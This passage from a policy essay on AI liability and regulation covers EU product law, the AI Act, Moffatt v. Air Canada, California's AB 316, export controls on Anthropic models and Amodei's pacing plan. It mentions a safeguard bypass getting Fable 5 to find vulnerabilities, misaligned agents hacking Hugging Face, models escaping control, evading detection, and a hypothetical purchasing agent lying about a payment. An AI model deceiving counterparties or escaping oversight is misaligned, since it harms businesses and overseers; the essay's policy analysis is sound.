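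This scheme gives the most weight to social relationships. A cleaning robot could move to a higher group because its owner came to depend on it for company, even if its software had not changed. That dependence is a sensible reason to protect the owner, but it is a poor guide to other dangers, because an agent that breaks into computers and never talks to anyone could be placed in the lowest group, with the robot arm. Ning and Ding would also protect companion robots from "arbitrary deactivation", which could make it harder to switch off a faulty one.

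Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, look at power instead. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They consider a system's economic and physical power, its formal authority, and its influence on what people know and the stories they believe. They argue that each actor should be able to check the others, as in a constitution. They do not claim that AI is conscious or should be a legal person.

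This approach covers systems that Ning and Ding's might miss. A model that scores loan applications doesn't form relationships or make long-term plans, but it can affect millions of people. The idea of a fourth actor is less convincing. Constitutional checks work partly because judges and legislators want to defend their own powers, while a company that owns a model can usually change what the model does. Treating the two as separate actors could make it easier for the company to blame the model.

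A practical scheme would probably base its controls on what a system can do, how long it acts without approval and how many people it can affect. An agent that tidies one person's calendar might need only an identifier. If its owner connected it to a company's bank account, it would also need spending limits and insurance.

### When the machine is more capable than its overseers

All of these controls work only if somebody can notice a violation, understand it and act on it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt asks what would happen if AI agents became better than people at most intellectual work. Such an agent might avoid obvious offences and commit ones that people could not detect.

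An AI might cause harm without even breaking the law. Kolt cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws, and telling it to make the "maximum profit legally". Schneier expected it to find loopholes, including some too complicated for people to understand. Billions of agents could also make rapid decisions that are each harmless but destructive together, and courts mostly judge one act at a time.

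AI may also help to write the rules. According to Kolt, five employees and several Claude models helped write Anthropic's constitution for Claude. If agents eventually draft laws as well, they could weaken those that apply to them.

Kolt recognises that the law already deals with companies and governments, which are more powerful than any individual, though with mixed success. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a company run entirely by AI agents would have nobody inside it to refuse an order or testify in court.

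Since penalties may not work on these systems, Kolt turns to an older debate about why people obey the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about the consequences for himself. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that in a healthy legal system people also use the law as a standard for judging their own conduct. An AI agent that used the law this way would keep to its purpose even when nobody was watching. Kolt considers it an open question whether anyone can build such an agent.

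Kolt also discusses having advanced AI systems check one another, which works only if the checkers are trustworthy. Another option Kolt discusses is requiring developers to put obedience to the law into the documents they use to train models, which works only if the training succeeds. Hard limits on access might keep working longer than the other controls, but models have already exploited flaws in real servers, and a more capable system would presumably find more flaws.

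The remaining option is to control the people who build such systems. Salib and Goldstein mention a ban on creating dangerously capable AI until alignment methods are good enough to make it safe. They say a ban might be wise if it were feasible, but they see political, practical and strategic obstacles. In their own proposal, they assume that nobody has managed to impose one.

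## How current law classifies AI

European and North American law places duties on people and companies rather than on AI systems, as the human-responsibility view recommends. But legislators and courts have described AI itself in very different ways. The same AI purchasing agent may count as a product, as part of its user's business, or as an export that needs a licence. The description largely determines who can claim against whom, and for what kind of loss.

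### AI as a product

The European Union (EU) treats AI most explicitly as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats an AI company as a manufacturer. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

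The directive partly addresses Ning and Ding's objection that manufacturers lose control of systems that keep adapting. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect came from an update or a machine-learning algorithm still under the manufacturer's control, or if the manufacturer failed to supply a necessary security update. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour also remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

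Victims can rarely show what went wrong inside a trained model, so the directive makes their cases easier to prove. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the damage. They do not have to explain how the AI system works. A company can still avoid liability by proving that nobody, not just the company itself, could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Governments may remove this defence for particular types of product.

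These rules suit a robot lawnmower better than an office agent. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. They cannot claim for property they use only for work, or for data they use even partly for work. Pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage, is not by itself grounds for a claim under the directive, and neither is a breach of privacy or discrimination. If an agent deleted a hospital's records, a patient physically harmed as a result might have a claim, but the hospital would not.

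Agents that shop, book and write emails mostly cause kinds of loss that the directive does not cover. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. It contrasts this with the bank JPMorgan, which makes the client bear any losses from an AI agent. Other laws may still allow a claim for lost money, but the claimant usually has to prove a breach of contract or carelessness.

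In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law that would have made it easier to prove carelessness involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive such rules. One Green member argued that people don't call a product innovative when it harms them, giving the example of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house.

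The start date also depends on when each country writes the directive into its own law. Austria had held a consultation but had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it, so an Austrian injured by faulty software that month would probably have to rely on the old rules.

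### The AI Act's risk classes

Product liability applies after someone is hurt, while the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is meant to prevent the injury. It bans some uses of AI and, for others, borrows from product safety law by requiring checks before a system goes on sale. Regulators began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). But most of its demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and in June EU governments approved delaying those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

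Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU AI Act is a poor fit for agents because it regulates separate models and systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas, such as education or justice. Providers of a general-purpose model have extra duties if the model has advanced capabilities, estimated mainly from the computing power used to train it. Regulators can apply both tests before an agent has done anything.

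What an agent can do depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings. Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in the same office. That system then moved to *The Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Testing it in Anthropic's office would not have revealed these problems.

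The sums were trivial, but a similar agent could have access to a company's bank account. That access would increase the risk, but the duties the Act imposes might stay the same.

The Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that deployers may have to assess risks without enough information from the developer. Companies that supply only a tool, such as a browser or a payment service, largely fall outside the Act's categories, even though the tool may be what makes an agent dangerous.

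Regulators also depend heavily on reports that companies file before release. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had about 125 staff in late 2025, only some of whom worked on safety or enforcement. METR, which mainly evaluates the risks of agents built on the most advanced models, had 30 staff. The AI Office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, while Britain's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000.

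Ning and Ding criticise the same classes for a different reason. The Act classifies both a robot that comforts a grieving child and an algorithm that suggests videos as "limited risk", although a family may come to depend on the robot. For an agent that spends money, however, access and permissions matter more than any relationship.

Still, regulating artefacts has one advantage that the critics underrate. An authority can order a company to withdraw a model or a system, but not an "environment". The Act also lets authorities ask service providers to cut off access to a model or system. Gardhouse and colleagues mention an alternative from California and New York, where the strictest duties depend on the developer's size, but they admit that it may miss dangerous agents from smaller companies. They would rather make more use of contract law, tort law (the rules on compensating people for wrongs)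 and financial regulation, which already cover the settings where agents work.

### The company answers for its machine

The best-known case under those older rules is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline tried to blame its chatbot for wrong advice about a bereavement discount. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal that hears small claims decided that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. The airline therefore had to take reasonable care that the chatbot's answers were accurate, as it would with any other page. Another page gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to check one part of the site against another. It awarded the customer, Jake Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees.

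The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. An agent that negotiates by email with strangers is harder to describe as part of a website. In the United States, though, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, already allows two programs to form a binding contract even if no person knew about it.

California has since banned the defense that Air Canada tried. Under AB 316, which became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can no longer defend a civil case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Some AI developers had tried to argue that the AI system, and not the company, caused the harm, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Supporters of the bill told the governor in a letter on the University of San Diego's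 website (2025) that even the bill's opponents agreed this should be the law.

AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI agent acted by itself, but it doesn't create a new right to compensation. The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 316* reproduces, still allows defendants to bring evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. A defendant can therefore still argue that nobody could have expected the agent to act as it did. The law will matter most where a company has no better argument than the agent's independence, and less where the agent did something truly surprising, which is when a claimant most needs help.

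### AI as a non-person

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested "electronic personality" for robots, but only as a recommendation, alongside more ordinary ideas such as compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against it. They argued that no existing legal status would fit, because robots with the status of natural persons might claim human rights, and robots with the status of companies would need people behind them to direct them.

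The Commission never proposed the status, and in 2020 the Parliament reversed its position, stating in a resolution on liability that AI systems did not need legal personality. But several current proposals for AI agents still include something like the insurance and registration ideas.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, in a statute that also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded a similar list from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes plants, bodies of water and weather. These lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes as about machines. A 2025 Ohio bill was more directly about AI. It would have declared AI systems non-sentient and barred them from owning property,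 running companies and marrying.

Ning and Ding call the Idaho and Utah laws reactive and object that they offer no status between a tool and a full person. The laws' bans on AI personhood clearly block proposals such as Salib and Goldstein's, under which an AI system could own property and sue. The bans may not block O'Keefe and colleagues' idea of a legal actor, which has duties without being a person, though a court would have to decide. The laws also don't determine which human or company should pay when an agent causes harm.

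### If a human had done it

A few bills borrow the rules for human conduct without giving the machine legal status. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. These included harm caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same act by a human would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and he did not object to this clause.

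California kept the comparison in the law it passed a year later, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act requires large developers to plan for "catastrophic" risks, meaning risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One kind of incident it covers is a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

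The definition also covers a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. No crime for humans quite matches that, so the legislators had to describe it directly. This supports O'Keefe's point that the comparison with people fails when machines do things people cannot.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a clause much like SB 1047's when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's enacted law. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses California's definition, which still compares AI conduct with human conduct, but more narrowly than the original clause did.

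In both states, the standard only helps determine which dangers a large developer must plan for and report. It does not make the model guilty of anything or give victims a right to sue. Courts may therefore never have to decide what it would mean for a model to have the intent that murder or theft requires.

Of all these texts, Rhode Island's H 5224, a 2025 bill that did not become law, came closest to holding machines to human standards. It would still have placed liability on the developer rather than the model. A developer would have been liable to people who were not users of its model, even without being at fault, if the model did something that would have been a tort or a crime had a human done it.

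### AI as a controlled export

The US government has also treated AI models as subject to export controls. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a government order that barred all foreign nationals from using two models the company had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

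Export controls depend on who receives a technology. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

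The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no special ability, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still built a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration believed Anthropic had not responded seriously to the concerns.

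Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the US government lifted its export controls on June 30. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The episode challenges the view that code needs no special control, although the United States had already restricted strong encryption software as a munition in the 1990s. It also shows how quickly a government can stop a model, at least when nobody outside the company has downloaded the weights.

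Export control is, however, a crude way to govern AI behaviour. The restriction depended on users' nationality, not on what they asked the model to do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department imposed the controls, reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

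### A purchase that goes wrong

Suppose a small hotel tells its AI agent to buy dining tables. The agent orders forty made-to-measure oak tables from a joinery firm, and nobody at the hotel sees their messages. When the firm asks for a deposit before starting work, the agent falsely replies that the bank has already approved the payment. Two weeks later the agent finds cheaper tables elsewhere and cancels the order. By then the firm has spent €40,000 on timber and wages, and the tables are no use to anyone else.

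| Legal approach | Who would pay the joinery | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody | The joinery is a company, and it lost only money |
| EU AI Act | Nobody | Buying tables is not a high-risk use, and the Act gives victims no right to sue |
| The user answers for the agent, as in *Moffatt* and AB 316 | The hotel | It cannot blame the agent's independence |
| Electronic personality | The agent | It would pay from its own fund, as far as the money went |
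| Bans on AI personhood | Not the agent | The bans do not decide which person or company pays |
| Human yardstick in California and New York | Nobody | The loss is far below $1 billion, and victims have no claim |
| Human yardstick in Rhode Island's failed bill | Probably the developer | A human buyer who lied about the payment would have committed a tort |
| Export controls | Nobody | They restrict who may use a model |

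In most places today, the joinery would sue the hotel for breaking the contract. The joinery would not need to prove that the agent intended anything, or that the hotel was careless in using it. The false message about the bank might support a second claim. The hotel could argue that the joinery should have waited for the deposit, and a court might reduce the damages for that reason, at least on the second claim.

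The hotel could then try to recover the €40,000 from the company that sold it the agent. The directive would not help, because the hotel is a company and has only lost money. The hotel's best chance would be its contract with the seller, but the seller probably wrote it and may have limited its liability to a few months' fees.

If the hotel went bankrupt before paying, the joinery would have to seek compensation from the developer or the seller, with whom it has no contract. It would need to prove that one of them had been careless, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss between strangers. In California, AB 316 would stop the developer from arguing that the agent had acted on its own. The joinery would still have to show that the developer could have foreseen an agent lying about a deposit. It could cite as evidence the experiments in which negotiating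 agents invented budget limits and costs.

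## The cost of too much control and of too little

The joinery firm may never recover its €40,000. A law requiring a bond for every purchasing agent would protect it, but thousands of businesses whose agents never cause trouble would also have to pay for bonds. Governments face a similar choice over much larger dangers, and they have to make it before anyone knows how dangerous advanced AI will be.

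Suppose, for simplicity, that AI is either manageable, meaning people can contain its harms and recover from them, or hazardous, meaning some systems could cause a catastrophe. Control can be either light, relying mostly on liability and voluntary testing, or strict, requiring developers to get permission to train or release their most capable models. The main loss differs across the four combinations.

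| | Light control | Strict control |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is manageable** | Unrecovered harm: some victims of ordinary accidents get nothing | Delayed benefits: useful products arrive late or never |
| **AI is hazardous** | Loss of control: a disaster that people may be unable to reverse | Concentrated power: the danger shrinks, but a few officials and companies decide who may build AI |

People can die when a useful technology is delayed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of driverless cars, which they say people resist even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

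Amodei also describes the harm that too little control could do. In September 2026 he warned that a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those that hacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might exist within 6 to 12 months. He feared that it could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, and the Hugging Face hack itself did very little economic damage.

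If AI is hazardous, strict control may be worth having, but it gives a lot of power to whoever grants the permissions and to the few companies that obtain them. Light control can also concentrate power if one company gets far ahead of the rest.

### A break-even calculation

One way to compare the options is by expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. Strict control pays for itself if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

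probability of disaster × loss × share of risk removed > cost of control

Suppose, for illustration, that strict controls cost 2 units, a disaster would cost 500, and the controls remove 40% of the risk. Because 40% of 500 is 200, the controls save, on average, 200 times the probability of a disaster without them. They break even when that probability is 2 ÷ 200, or 1%.

The answer changes a great deal with the share of risk removed, even if the other numbers stay the same:

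| Share of risk removed | Probability at which strict control breaks even |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 1% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 8% |

Two people who both put the chance of disaster at 3% could disagree about strict control because one might think it would remove 40% of the risk and the other only 5%. Public arguments about AI tend to be about how likely a disaster is, but how well the controls would work matters just as much.

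Strict control can also save more than it costs and still not be the best option. Suppose that better defences in hospitals and power stations would cost 1 unit and remove 30% of the expected loss. At a probability of 1%, where strict control only breaks even, these defences would save 1.5 units. They would also leave less loss for strict control to prevent, so if strict control removed 40% of what remained, its break-even probability would rise from 1% to about 1.4%.

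### Where would the probability come from?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, these estimates are personal judgements, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events, as insurers have for car crashes, nor a precise model, as poker players have from knowing the cards in the pack.

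This is a serious objection to any policy that makes sense at a probability of 3% but not at 0.3%, since nobody can tell those two apart. But a government still has to choose, and if it accepted the other numbers in the example and rejected strict control, it would be acting as if the probability were below 1%.

The calculation is perhaps more useful for identifying what people disagree about. Researchers can study some of the inputs, such as how often evaluators catch faults deliberately planted in a model. They could also measure how long a restricted ability stays out of public reach. Both would help show how much risk the controls remove.

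Amodei objects to a fixed probability for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this conclusion more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse, but he doesn't think this shows that careful ones can make it small.

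Strict control can also create dangers. A government with the power to stop training could use that power against a company that had annoyed the president. A licensing system might leave hospitals and banks dependent on two or three models with the same faults. In the example, if strict control added a 0.2% chance of a separate loss of 500, the expected loss from strict control would rise from 2 to 3, and the break-even probability would rise from 1% to 1.5%.

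The calculation also treats permanent and temporary losses alike. A government can lift a waiting period next year, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. This is a good reason to be cautious for a while if researchers are likely to learn more soon. But caution can also cause permanent losses. Patients can die while regulators are holding up a treatment, and governments can be slow to give up new powers.

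### Extraordinary measures

Kapoor and Narayanan examine the costs of strict control in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI is changing the labour market slowly but thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary limits on what companies can sell.

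They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people because of a harm that has not happened yet, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. A measure with more of these features needs a better justification.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main comparison is with nuclear weapons. Stopping their spread has taken a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. These efforts have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no similar bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are well known and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of public reach would have to license releases and restrict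 models with downloadable weights. It might eventually control which research people could publish.

Earlier attempts to restrict digital technology are not encouraging. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also put export controls on encryption, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid these restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

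A delay of a few months may still be valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they call US export controls on chips a modest measure. But they oppose making restriction the main defence, because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it.

Their argument is mostly about misuse, in which a criminal or a hostile state gets hold of a capable model. It applies less well to the danger that a developer loses control of its own model. That danger would appear first inside the few companies with the most advanced systems, and a rule for those companies could address it without restricting what the public can download. But other developers would eventually reach the same level, and the rule would then have to cover them too.

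### Resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan would spend more on resilience. When worms began to spread through the early internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Some of the testing tools, which anyone could download, could find flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

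That transition was painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think government help might have reduced the damage. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at real risk, and want experts to use AI to find weaknesses in those systems before attackers do. They also suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks.

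Resilience is a good investment across a wide range of estimates of AI risk, because hospitals already suffer cyberattacks. But a legislature has to fund it and many agencies have to cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. They think this is one reason orders to a few AI companies are so tempting. Resilience also helps only with harm that people can survive and repair, so a hospital's backup files would be of little use if an AI system permanently escaped human control.

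### Amodei's plan

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed strict controls on the most advanced models. Parekh (2026) summarises the plan in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they started training it, when they started using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would check whether the model could help with biological or computer attacks, escape control or threaten national security. The government could block a release or stop a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, as examiners do in banks.

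According to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

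Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei says it may extend. If a laboratory produced a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 12%, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could continue with the older model during the wait. The Straits Times sees the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with rivals.

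Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei says this let the company move staff to security work, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. A delay is much more useful if developers do work like this than if they only wait.

Amodei opposes a general pause. He considers it infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and does not want to give up the benefits. He believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. In September he argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling capable agents. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

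In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast development goes and speeding up again when security and institutions are ready. He warns that there is no agreed way to do this. Amodei's plan is more specific than most, but someone would still have to decide which abilities count as dangerous and which safeguards are good enough.

The plan is extraordinary by some of Kapoor and Narayanan's three tests but not by others. It would restrict developers before any catastrophe. But it would go through Congress, and Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The June export order that made Anthropic switch off two models had no such procedure. Whether the burden would fall on the right people depends on the type of harm, because a developer is directly responsible if a model escapes from its own laboratory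 but only indirectly responsible if a criminal misuses the model.

Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. In January 2026, Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* similarly criticized an earlier essay, in which Amodei proposed starting with transparency laws and adding binding rules later. California had taken almost three years after the release of ChatGPT to pass a fairly light transparency law, while Amodei expected very powerful AI within one or two years. The November plan goes much further, but Congress may be no faster than California.

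### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself, often by keeping competitors out. Sacks argues that a business making many small models for particular customers cannot absorb the fixed costs of tests and audits, while a big laboratory with one family of models can.

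The argument about fixed costs is sound in principle. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. How many small companies would have to pay depends on the threshold legislators set. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of the computing power that leading models need. A higher threshold would exempt more small developers. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which people can download and alter until few safeguards are left.

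In August, Sacks had already accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing does not have to lead to regulatory capture. This reply shows that capture can be avoided, but not that Amodei's plan would avoid it.

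The details of the plan count somewhat against the charge. A company looking for protection would probably want one federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and immunity from lawsuits if it complies. Amodei instead wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, and says that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from liability. However, the liability he describes applies to companies that fail to take reasonable care, a standard that is easier on developers than the EU's no-fault rule for defective products.

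Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He has called the fears about AI "a panic" and holds developers responsible for making their products safe (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He says laboratories that think they are moving too fast can slow down without asking for anything in return. But liability is a weak deterrent against damage that no company could pay for, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars that Amodei fears. Anthropic's own 14 days also suggest that a company will not slow down by itself as much as its chief executive thinks everyone should.

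Amodei and Sacks both have interests in the outcome. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and the company went public in November. Rules that held back its competitors could protect its lead, although delaying its own models costs it money. Sacks has made his career investing in technology companies, which often prefer lighter rules. He also advises a president who has signed an order to curb state AI laws.

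These interests are a reason to check what each man says, but they don't make it false. A start-up's compliance costs are the same whether an investor or a consumer group calculates them, and whether AI speeds up AI research doesn't depend on who says it does. Interests matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as what Anthropic says about models it hasn't released. Evaluators inside the company would make the public less dependent on its word.

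### Measures that both camps accept

Kapoor and Narayanan say that people who see AI as a normal technology and people who do not can agree on transparency, audits and legal safe harbours for researchers who test AI systems in good faith. This fits the list in *Common Ground*. Amodei's plan also includes audits and the disclosure of serious incidents. He and Sacks both want to keep liability but disagree about whether it is enough. Both sides also support better public defences, since Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for stopping attacks by badly built or misused AI.

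| Measure | What it offers if AI is manageable | What it offers if AI is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reports | Companies find ordinary faults sooner | Governments may get a warning before a disaster |
| Safe harbours for researchers | More outsiders look for flaws | More people can check a developer's claims |
| Liability for careless developers | More victims recover their losses | Little, if the damage exceeds what any company can pay |
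| Stronger defences for hospitals and power grids | Fewer ordinary attacks succeed | Some disasters do less damage |

Each of these measures would be useful even if no disaster ever happened, and none requires anyone to settle how likely one is. But they would not stop a developer from training a model it could not control, and Amodei wants a power to block training in that case. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, promising to police themselves. On December 2, VandeHei and Allen reported that there were still no new laws or real enforcement.
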